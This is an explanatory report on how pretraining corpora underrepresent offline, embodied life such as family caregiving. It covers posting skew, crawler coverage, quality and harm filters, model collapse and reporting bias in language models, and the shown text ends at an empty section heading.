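# What internet text leaves out about embodied, offline life

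## How lived experience becomes training text

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when developers run it through trillions of tokens of text, called the pretraining corpus, and adjust it to give the actual next token a higher probability. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares these corpora to archives. People choose what goes in, usually through automatic rules, and the omissions resemble what archivists call silences.

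Most training text comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens that is 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% computer code, with the remainder drawn from mathematics and encyclopedias. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a foundation that collects web pages automatically. Its archive for October 2026 alone holds 2.16 billion pages.

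Value learning is the attempt to infer what people care about from evidence such as their words, choices or surroundings. If the words come mostly from people who write, and mostly describe the parts of life that prompt writing, a system's inferences could reflect what people post about rather than what matters to them.

### Four places to drop out

In an invented example, a woman in her fifties spends an afternoon looking after her father, who had a stroke last winter. She gets him from the bed to the chair on the third try, warms some soup and waits while he swallows, sees that the skin on his heel has gone red, moves the pillow, strips the sheets, and talks to him about a neighbour's dog. By six o'clock she has worked for five hours, and nobody has written any of it down.

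Some people could not post about their daily lives even if they wanted to. In November, ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated that 2 billion people were offline. The other 6.3 billion, 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The rate is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% among city residents compared with 63% in rural areas.

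Many people who are online rarely or never write there. An old rule of thumb says that 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% produce most of the content. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) warn that this rule hasn't been rigorously tested, and they found a less extreme split in their own data. They collected 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left between 2008 and 2020 on the most-read articles of Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. These figures cover only people who commented at least once. Kim and Noh cite an estimate that 87% of Koreans rely on Naver for online news, and South Korea has about 50 million people, so most readers are probably missing from the data.

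The skew is steeper on TikTok, where Pew Research Center (2024) found that the most prolific quarter of adult users in the United States made 98% of that group's public videos. Pew had earlier found something similar on Twitter. Some research on online inequality concerns attention more than output, and the two can differ. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) studied X, YouTube and the lightly moderated network Gab. They found that likes and comments went mostly to a few users in nearly every dataset, while posting sometimes looked more even, perhaps because their five-day windows were too short for heavy posters to post much more than others. A minority produces most of the material on the platforms where researchers have counted output, but the size of that minority varies widely and depends on whether users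 who never post are counted.

People who post also differ from people who don't. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) found that as political posting declined, the people who kept posting about politics came increasingly from the most polarized part of the population. Politics is very different from stroke care, but the finding is a reason not to treat posters as a random sample of the population.

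Suppose the daughter does write something. She texts her sister that he ate half the soup and the heel is red again. She leaves a note on the fridge for whoever comes in the morning. Both are first-hand records of the afternoon, and neither will ever be on the open web. A public post might not last long enough to matter: some of the roughly 20 people whom the British regulator follows for Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) now prefer posts that expire, such as Instagram Stories. In Ofcom's much larger survey, 49% of adult social media users said they actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. (Ofcom changed its method in between, so the size of the drop is only indicative.)

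Now suppose she keeps a public blog. A crawler finds pages by following links, and it cannot fetch everything it finds. Common Crawl prioritizes sites by harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that the rest of the web can reach in a few links, so a blog with four readers scores badly. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* points out that Common Crawl is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, and that favouring often-linked domains makes digitally marginalized communities less likely to appear.

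It is hard to measure how much goes missing this way. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), Malte Ostendorff of the Common Crawl Foundation compared crawl records with the scores of quality filters, the rules or classifiers that decide which crawled pages stay in a corpus. "Quality" here means a classifier's guess at how useful a page is for training. Ostendorff estimates that each crawl examined missed tens of millions of pages that the filters would have rated highly, although the crawler already knew their addresses. The missing pages were mainly on a small share of sites, and the crawler had fetched nearly all the known pages of most sites, which is some good news for small blogs. But a crawler can fetch only pages that it knows about and that still exist. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) found that even a dedicated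 crawl of German academic sites captures about 46% of the addresses it could reach, and that only about 73% of addresses persist from one year to the next.

Website owners can also turn crawlers away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. In a September 2025 survey of the million most-visited websites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter blocked the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data. If the daughter posts on a large platform instead of her own blog, the platform decides which crawlers to turn away.

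The last stage is filtering. Olmo 3 describes a process that started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, repetitive text and everything the software did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix, about 1.2% of the starting number. The loss is smaller than that figure suggests, since two-thirds of the documents that survived the first rules were exact copies of others, often because Common Crawl had visited the same page many times.

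*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller project that filtered its text less drastically. The researchers used rules and duplicate removal to cut 1.6 trillion raw tokens to 200 billion, then picked 29 billion of those to train a small model. Our carer's blog could fail at several of these steps for reasons unrelated to its worth. An entry that reads "Slept badly. Heel better." may be too short, and the language filter would remove a blog in Polish whatever it said. Audits can test whether filters also remove some groups' writing more often than others', and Desai and colleagues cite evidence that some do.

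### What "thin" can mean

People who say that some part of life is thinly covered may be making any of three complaints, each of which needs a different remedy.

The simplest way an experience can be underrepresented in training text is that people have written little about it relative to the number of people involved or the hours they spend on it. Crawling more of the web or filtering it less strictly would help only if more writing about the experience exists.

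A topic may also have plenty of texts but few first-hand ones. Stroke care is probably an example. Hospitals publish leaflets about it, insurers explain what they cover, and researchers survey carers and report averages. These are second-hand accounts, written by people outside the situation they describe. They can be accurate and still leave out what an afternoon of care was like for the carer and the patient. The first-hand share is hard to measure because, as Desai and colleagues note, most corpora include little or no information about where a text came from.

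AI-written text now makes that count harder. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl archives and corrected for AI detector errors. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites of the web and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. Ordinary people are most likely to write about their own lives on these less central sites. The estimate includes edited text, though, so it would count a carer's first-hand account that she had asked a chatbot to tidy up.

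Some texts also lack the content of the experience. The daughter may write honestly and at length about herself but put down only "got him into the chair", leaving out where she set her feet and how she could tell from his breathing that he was about to push. She omits some of this because it seems too obvious to mention, which is one source of reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which she uses without being able to state it fully. A thousand more blogs like hers would fix the shortage of first-hand texts but might add little of this missing detail.

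### The share of text an activity leaves

A simple formula covers the first complaint, the one about quantity. Let i stand for an activity such as caring for someone. Its share of the text in a corpus is

s_i = t_i r_i k_i / Σ_j (t_j r_j k_j)

where t_i is the activity's share of lived hours, r_i is its reporting rate (how much text people write and post per hour of it), and k_i is the fraction of that text which the corpus keeps. The sum in the denominator runs over all activities. The afternoon's four exits fall into two pairs: writing nothing and keeping the text private both lower r, while crawling and filtering both lower k.

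This invented example counts only two activities, care and desk work, and a population spends 20 hours a week on each. An hour of care yields 1 page of posted text, and an hour of desk work yields 10. The corpus keeps 80% of the care pages and 90% of the desk pages. Care then contributes 20 × 1 × 0.8 = 16 pages and desk work 20 × 10 × 0.9 = 180, so care accounts for half the hours but only about 8% of the corpus. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

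| What changes | Care pages | Desk pages | Care's share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 180 | 8% |
| The corpus keeps all care text | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Carers write twice as much | 32 | 180 | 15% |
| Carers write as much as desk workers | 160 | 180 | 47% |

Perfect retention of care text moves the share by only two percentage points, so in this example the loss lies in the writing. Dividing care's pages by desk work's shows why:

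(20/20) × (1/10) × (0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.089

The gap in writing reduces the amount of text about care tenfold relative to desk work, and the gap in keeping reduces it by a further factor of 1.125. To match the writing gap, the crawl and the filters together would have to discard 91% of care text while discarding only 10% of desk text. That could happen to some kinds of writing. A corpus limited to English, for instance, discards nearly all the care text in Polish, so for Polish carers the loss at the filter could be the larger one. Which stage matters most has to be measured separately for each part of life, and good measurements of r are scarce.

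By this formula, filtering changes each activity's share of the text only if k differs between activities. If Olmo 3's 1.2% applied equally to every activity, k would cancel out and the shares would be the same after filtering as before. A small share can also still be a lot of text. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, which is 2.5 billion tokens. One could repeat the calculation on first-hand texts alone if there were a way to identify them, but no version of it would measure what the texts leave out.

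Current frontier models also train on images, audio and video, so they may learn things that text leaves out. A phone video of someone helping a stroke patient out of bed can show the foot placement missing from the blog entry. But someone has to film and post it, and the TikTok figures suggest that few people will.

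## What audits of web corpora count and what filters remove

Auditors of web corpora start from pages that a crawler has already fetched. They can count those pages by topic and check whose pages a filter removes. In the formula above, this measures part of k, the fraction kept, but gives no information about r, the reporting rate.

### Twenty-four topics, none of them care

Wettig and colleagues sorted their 200-billion-token corpus twice, once by topic and once by format, with 24 labels each time. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a much smaller classifier to imitate it on the rest. (Where the large model was confident about a topic, the small one agreed with it 93.5% of the time.)

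Entertainment is the biggest topic on English pages, with 8.1% of the tokens. Politics has 7.9%, finance and business 7.5%, sports and fitness 7.3%, health 6.5%, home and hobbies 5.9%, and science and technology 4.1%. Social life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, has 4.8%. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found less science and more about business and food in Romanian web text.

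Nearly a third of the corpus is in formats where ordinary people can write about their own lives. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9% of tokens, compared with 11.5% for product pages and 9.0% for news articles. Comment sections and discussion forums add 8.3%. Many bloggers write about films or phones, though. A rough estimate of how much blogging is about family and friends is possible if we assume that blogs make up the same share of every topic. Social life is 4.8% of the corpus, so personal blogs about it would be 22.9% of that, or about 1.1% of the corpus (some 2.2 billion tokens). This is probably an underestimate, since people presumably blog about their families more readily than about topics such as insurance.

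The labels are too coarse for most of the questions in this report. Mining, agriculture, manufacturing, utilities and construction share one label, "Industrial", which holds 1.7% of the tokens, compared with 3.0% for games. Wettig and colleagues merged the smaller topics to keep the list short and give every label a reasonable amount of text, so a dairy farmer's diary and a catalogue of steel pipe get the same label. Care has no label. The guidelines put medicine under health, family under social life, and health insurance under finance and business, and each page gets a single label. The daughter's blog from the previous section might be labelled health on the day she writes about her father's heel and social life on the day she writes about the neighbour's dog.

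### What counts as quality

Her label matters because developers choose which pages to train on and usually judge that choice by the resulting model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

Wettig and colleagues looked for the best mixture of topics for two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, a model must pick the sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. The researchers trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures, fitted a regression to predict a benchmark result from a mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result. No topic could grow more than 6.5-fold. They then did the same for formats.

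The researchers also examined two existing quality filters. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. The filter from DCLM, an open project for comparing training datasets, gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, they kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus, and counted what was left.

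| Label | Whole corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Industrial | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
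| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 6.7% | 5.1% |

The data mix predicted to work best for MMLU drops nearly all the text about social life and is one-quarter science. The mix predicted to work best for HellaSwag nearly triples the share of text about home and hobbies and is one-fifth tutorials, a format that includes recipes and do-it-yourself guides. The researchers warn that these predictions come from small, noisy runs and may not carry over to larger models. Still, the two mixes differ so much that "quality" can hardly mean the same thing for both benchmarks.

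The filter columns make it possible to estimate k for each topic. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised science's share from 4.1% to 15.8% while keeping 15% of all tokens, so it kept about 0.15 × 15.8/4.1 = 58% of the science text. The same calculation gives 33% for health, 21% for the industrial label, 8% for home and hobbies and 4% for social life. The classifier was about 14 times as likely to keep science text as text about family and friends. A strict educational filter can therefore create a larger gap between topics than the tenfold gap in writing between care and desk work in the invented example. The DCLM filter produced a much smaller gap, keeping about 31% of the science text and 14% of the social life text.

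Whether a filter keeps the daughter's diary entry about a sore heel depends a good deal on whether the classifier labels it as health or social life. Its chances aren't great under either label, because a filter also ranks pages within a topic, and a hospital's leaflet on pressure sores looks more educational than her entry. FineWeb-Edu's classifier quadrupled the share of encyclopedia-style articles and cut the share of personal blogs by nearly a third.

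Wettig and colleagues tested the effect of filtering by training models with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 34.3%, and the score on a set of easy science questions from 62.2% to 71.9%. Scores fell slightly on the tests closest to everyday life, from 57.5% to 56.0% on HellaSwag, from 71.3% to 69.9% on a test of physical common sense, and from 49.9% to 47.9% on one about social situations. Drops of one or two points could partly be noise. When the researchers set a quota for each topic and format and applied the same filter within the quotas, HellaSwag rose to 62.5% and physical common sense to 73.3%, with almost no loss on MMLU, and the social score recovered most of its drop.

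In a further test, they dropped the filter and copied its mixture of topics and formats, picking pages at random within each. This recovered 84% of the average benefit of the FineWeb-Edu filter, so most of that benefit, at least as benchmarks measure it, comes from topic and format. It recovered only 35% for the DCLM filter, whose benefit must therefore come largely from something else about the pages.

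Educational filtering is still common. The FineWeb-Edu dataset keeps web pages that a classifier scores at least 3 for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu among the model's training data, along with a version of the DCLM corpus run through the same classifier. *DAiSy* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, uses FineWeb-Edu as its high-quality target.

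### Home inspectors, quilters and mothers

Topic labels don't show who wrote a page, so *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses "about" pages, where people introduce themselves. It draws on 10.3 million English-language websites with such a page, found in Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023, and pairs each "about" page with one other page from the same site. About 2.6 million of the sites belonged to individuals and the rest to organizations.

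The researchers next extracted what the individuals called themselves. They marked self-descriptions by hand in 1,000 sentences and trained a language model to recognise more, because searching for job titles would have picked up other people, such as a wife or a customer. From "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother", the model should extract all three roles. It found at least one role on 78% of individuals' pages, and the analysis covers the 780 roles that occurred at least a thousand times.

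Lucy and colleagues then applied ten filters that developers had used for models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA. Five score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or the pages that Reddit users link to. Four estimate whether a page is in English. One applies simple rules about length, repetition and common words. The researchers tested the nine filters that produce scores at a lenient cut-off, which removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, and a strict one, which keeps only the highest-scoring 10%. Two of the language filters needed slightly different cut-offs because of tied scores. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who people were, every group would lose about 10% of its pages in the first test and keep about 10% in the second.

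The lenient version of a filter modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. A filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 25% of quilters' pages, 24% of home inspectors' and 19% of those by people who called themselves handymen. A filter trained on Wikipedia itself removed 20% of pages by people who used the word "momma" and 19% of those by people who used "mama". Among the groups whose pages were kept most often, the strict GPT-3-style filter kept 38% of correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers', and the filter trained on Reddit's links kept 43% of game developers'.

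Some of these low scores probably have little to do with lived experience. Home inspectors' websites usually exist to sell inspections, and the sites of real estate agents, which are also selling something, scored almost as low. But Lucy and colleagues also compared all the pages for a role with those that used more of its typical vocabulary, and for the lowest-scoring roles the vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score further. It tended to raise the score for roles that a filter already favoured.

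Several results count against the idea that filters penalize ordinary people. The researchers expected organizations to do better than individuals, because organizations can pay editors, but found the reverse. The strict GPT-3-style filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organizations' pages. The rules about length and repetition removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'. Every scoring filter except the one trained on Wikipedia's citations also gave individuals' pages higher scores within most topics. Organizations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are lists of products.

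The filters also gave different results for pages by people calling themselves "mummy". In the lenient test, the Wikipedia-trained filter removed 18% of these pages. In the strict test, one of the language filters kept 29% of them, nearly three times the average. That may be because the pages consist of plain English sentences, whereas language filters tend to misclassify product names and specifications.

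Occupational prestige correlated weakly with the scores of the five reference-based filters (0.17 to 0.23), accounting for roughly 3% to 5% of the differences between roles. The researchers could not confirm any effect of a country's GDP. Three filters showed a weak correlation with GDP, but it disappeared when China was left out. Together, topic, region, length and the other variables explained at most 12% of the variation in any quality filter's scores, so most of the variation must come from differences between individual pages.

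These findings apply only to people who have a website and describe themselves on it, many of whom are artists, designers or photographers. The filters are also old now. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review from May 2026, still cites the 2024 audit to support its statement that quality filters exclude communities and topics. It also cites Gururangan and colleagues' earlier finding, from school newspapers, that such filters favour wealthy, educated and urban areas. An obvious next step would be to repeat the role analysis with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The result for "momma" could easily be worse, given how that classifier treats social life and personal blogs.

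### Word lists and harm classifiers

Developers also filter out harmful content, sometimes crudely. C4, the corpus behind Google's T5 model, left out any page with a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms, whatever the context. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The blocklist removed about 8% of all documents. Among documents that a classifier identified as African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, it removed 37%, reducing their number from 447,032 to 280,604.

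The classifier is unreliable. When three native speakers checked a sample, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents at every level of confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 37% therefore describes a mixture of everyday speech, song lyrics and junk. The same caution applies to the corpus totals, although they differ widely. The classifier picked out about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than this variety.

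Harm filters remove much less text than quality filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran both kinds over crawled sentences that mention people with a Wikidata entry. The C4-style blocklist removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men, and the other harm filters removed less than 1% for either group. A quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 33% of the sentences about Western women and 45% of those about Western men. So the blocklist was harder on women, but the quality filter removed far more text and was harder on men. (Having a Wikidata entry usually means being at least a little famous, so these figures may not hold for anyone else.)

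Human readers in one audit disagreed with most of what harm filters flagged. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a deployed system's inputs or outputs. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures aren't error rates for the web as a whole. The panel was also small, though the two students agreed with each other 85% of the time.

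The annotators' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, which came up 76 times. First-person testimony came up 16 times. One annotator wanted to keep a flagged description of how someone examines a wart, by scraping off a little rough skin to look for blood clots, for people who have warts. Stranisci and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which showed that blocklists remove harmless mentions of body parts. These filters flag plain writing about bodies more than writing about most other subjects, and bodies come up constantly in medicine and care.

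It is hard to know which of these findings apply to the leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that the recent ones rarely describe filters in enough detail to reproduce them. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 don't mention harm filtering of the training data.

Even full disclosure would leave the larger gap, because no audit of a corpus can count text that nobody wrote. Every percentage in these audits is a share of pages, sentences or tokens. Lucy and colleagues could work out what share of quilters' pages a filter removes, but not how many quilters have never had a page. Wettig and colleagues reported that social life makes up 4.8% of a corpus, but that figure doesn't show how much of their family lives people had written down. An auditor would need outside information, such as time-use surveys, to estimate how much is missing.

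### AI-written text in the next corpus

Visokay and colleagues estimate that roughly a quarter of crawlable pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. If so, new models are learning partly from the output of older ones. Repeated training on model output can make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse. A related worry, called knowledge collapse, is that the ideas in circulation will shrink to a narrow and possibly inaccurate set.

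Rare things disappear first when a model writes a new corpus based on an old one, because chance alone can leave them out. Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of n words, and a model that has learned the word frequencies perfectly writes a new corpus of the same length. The chance that the new corpus lacks the word is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Once a word is lost, it can return in later copies only if it is added from outside.

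Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, turns this into a general formula. Let q_t be the share of some set of facts or words that generation t holds. Then

q_{t+1} = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) q_t

where φ is the chance that fresh human text supplies an item, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that it has stopped being true since the last generation. If these values stay fixed, the share settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u)).

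A topic that people seldom write about is vulnerable because it depends heavily on copying. In an invented example, copying preserves 90% of items each time and nothing goes out of date. If fresh text supplies 90% of the items on a topic, models end up with 99% of them. If it supplies 10%, they end up with 53%, and if it supplies 5%, with 34%.

Le tested the fixed-world case with very simple models that learn which words follow which. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After twelve generations with no fresh text, about a fifth of the rarer words survived. With 10% fresh text, a little under half survived, and with 50%, about 87% did. When every generation also kept all the earlier text, no rare words disappeared.

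Filtering could make the loss much worse. One filter kept the output that a model of human writing rated most probable, and another kept output whose short word sequences matched a reference. Both left only 1% to 3% of the rare words, while discarding half the output at random caused no further loss. Favouring rare words preserved about half of them but produced models that were worse at predicting real human text. One of the filters that Lucy and colleagues audited also scores pages by how predictable they are, using a model trained on Wikipedia. But developers apply such filters to mixtures that include plenty of human writing, so the loss should be much smaller.

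Le fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained neural network, on its own output for ten generations, going back to the original pretrained weights each time. The model kept 59% of the rare words, whereas simple sampling would have left 33%. Le thinks this is probably because the original weights retain older knowledge.

The number of different models may matter too. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained each group on its pooled output ten times. The single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. Mixing in 10% original text each round helped, but less than using several models. Larger models and datasets made the collapse of a single model worse,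 which suggests that scale may not solve the problem, although the larger models still had only about 350 million parameters.

These experiments suggest that developers can avoid a runaway collapse by keeping their old crawls and continuing to add human text. They are weaker evidence about offline life because they measure rare words or how well models predict Wikipedia text, and a description of an afternoon spent caring for someone may contain no rare words. Old crawls also can't supply experiences that people haven't yet written about.

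Le's last argument is that people who can ask a model may stop finding things out for themselves and writing them down. Earlier work on model collapse assumed that fresh human text would always be available. In Le's mathematical model, asking spreads because it takes little effort, and the answers decay unless some people keep doing the harder work of learning first-hand. Nobody has shown that posts about everyday life are already disappearing for this reason, but a carer who asks a chatbot instead of a forum about a red heel gets a private answer and adds no post for the next crawl to collect.

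## Ordinary events that people do not write about

An adult takes roughly 20,000 breaths a day and most adults never murder anyone, yet murder came up more often than breathing in a large collection of web text from around 2006. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports word counts that Google compiled from about a trillion words of this text. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to about 1.9 million. "Hugged" occurred 610,040 times.

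Other ordinary things were also underreported. "Was late" occurred 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, although some of that gap must come from sentences like "it was late, so we went home". "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", even though most races have more losers than winners. People mentioned a person's head about a thousand times as often as a gallbladder.

Word counts are a crude measure. Nobody knows how many hugs there were in 2006, but the US Department of Transportation counts crashes. The last column of this table divides the crash mentions in Gordon and Van Durme's web text by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

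| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet plane crashes had more than twice as many mentions. A single plane crash produced about 18,000 times as much text as a single car crash. The comparison is rough because the web text covers other countries and years and includes fiction, but that can hardly explain a factor of 18,000. The last column gives the reporting rate per event instead of per hour. The invented example of care and desk work assumed only a tenfold difference in reporting rates.

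### Why people leave out the obvious

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation depends on cooperation. One of Grice's principles, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already know that people breathe, so a speaker who mentions it wastes their time or makes them wonder whether something is wrong. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also want to be interesting, and they offer five hypotheses about what gets reported:

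- The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. They mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but seldom a man with two legs or a yellow pencil.
- The more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even if it is unsurprising. News about a forest fire covers the houses and the people, and hardly ever the chipmunks.
- People leave out trivial facts even when they are unusual, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.
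- The bias depends on the genre. Sports pages have far more matches in them than crimes.
- Some basic knowledge almost never gets stated, because people are born with it, pick it up before they can talk, or absorb it along with the meanings of words. Nobody can grab something that is out of reach, and walking involves moving one's legs.

These are hypotheses with examples attached, and the paper doesn't test them one by one. They can also pull in opposite directions. The carer's afternoon with her father is predictable, which is a reason not to write about it, but it matters to her a great deal, which is a reason to write anyway. (How far people write about what they value bears directly on what a system can infer about values from text.)

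What seems obvious depends on who is writing. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) compare two photo captions from a research dataset, one describing "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl". In their reading, the caption writer treated white as the default for little girls and so didn't mention it. In a 20-billion-word corpus of online news, mostly American, they found "Black" before "woman" about three times as often as "white", although the United States has several times as many white women as Black women. They also found signs of the same pattern in language models. The omission is easy to miss because readers can't tell from the words "a woman" what the writer assumed about her.

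### How the obvious gets into text anyway

A careful reader can still infer many things that nobody states. Gordon and Van Durme point to presuppositions, which are beliefs that a speaker takes for granted and expects the listener to share. For example, "Both my legs hurt" makes sense only if people normally have two legs. A reader can also learn from disappointed expectations, as in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". The "but" shows that the speaker expected the glass to break, so dropped glasses presumably often do.

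Both kinds of evidence turn up in writing about care. The daughter's text to her sister that the heel is red "again" presupposes that it was red before. If she wrote that he got through his soup without coughing, for once, her sister could infer that he usually coughs. When someone reports an unusual day, the report therefore also contains some information about usual ones.

Gordon and Lenhart Schubert had already tried to collect rules by searching text for sentences about disappointed expectations. They concluded that such sentences were too rare and too varied in form to supply many rules. Indirect mentions are also skewed toward dramatic events. Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

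They thought reporting bias might, in the worst case, set an upper limit on how much human knowledge anyone could learn from text. But their software extracted claims one sentence at a time. A neural language model pools evidence from millions of contexts, so it might pick up regularities that no single sentence states.

### Murder, taps and bananas in early language models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the 2013 comparisons with three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used US statistics to estimate how often actions and events, from blinking to being murdered, occur in a person's lifetime. Then they had the models fill the gap in sentences such as "The person is ___" and treated each word's score as the model's estimate of how common the action was.

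The models' estimates were further from reality than the raw word counts were. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, where zero means identical, the word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse on breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated rare events such as dying, and BERT's top completion of "The person is ___" was "killed".

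Shwartz and Choi found the same mixture when they asked language models for the outcomes of events. After a sentence about a man turning on a tap, versions of GPT and GPT-2 sometimes continued with running water, but one continuation described blood spraying everywhere. After a sentence about a parking ticket, GPT-2 twice wrote that the driver was arrested. On two-choice questions, the best model chose the likelier cause or effect 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer.

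They also scored sentences in which an expected result doesn't happen. To test whether a bug in her cereal would put a girl off her food, they scored "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" as well as the direct claim that she lost it. For most models, this lowered the scores. The models linked related words, but "not" had little effect on their ratings, so they rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes didn't water.

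Results for colours were more encouraging. Shwartz and Choi hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences, and BERT and RoBERTa guessed about half of them correctly. Training the models on over a million more such sentences raised this to about 70%. But people mostly mention a thing's colour when it is unusual, so a model can get better at predicting text while becoming less accurate about the colours things usually are. After the extra training, both of the larger models' first guess for the colour of a banana was green.

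Measuring knowledge of colours properly requires human judgments, which *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected for 521 common objects. In *Are ever larger octopi still influenced by reporting biases?* (2022), Liu and Collier asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. These models did far better than small ones, and their answers were closer to human judgments than to the word pairings in Google Books. The wording of the prompt still mattered a lot. The final version of the study, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), reports that GPT-3 was right 62% of the time when the prompt began "It is common sense that the color of most" and then named the kind of object, and 46% of the time with a plainer prompt that left out "most".

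So larger models recovered much of what the word counts had hidden, at least about colour. Colour is an easy case, because one statement in a children's book that bananas are yellow is enough to correct any number of mentions of green bananas, and plenty of people have written that statement. Learning how often something happens is harder, because no single sentence about a hug shows how often people hug.

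### What captions leave out

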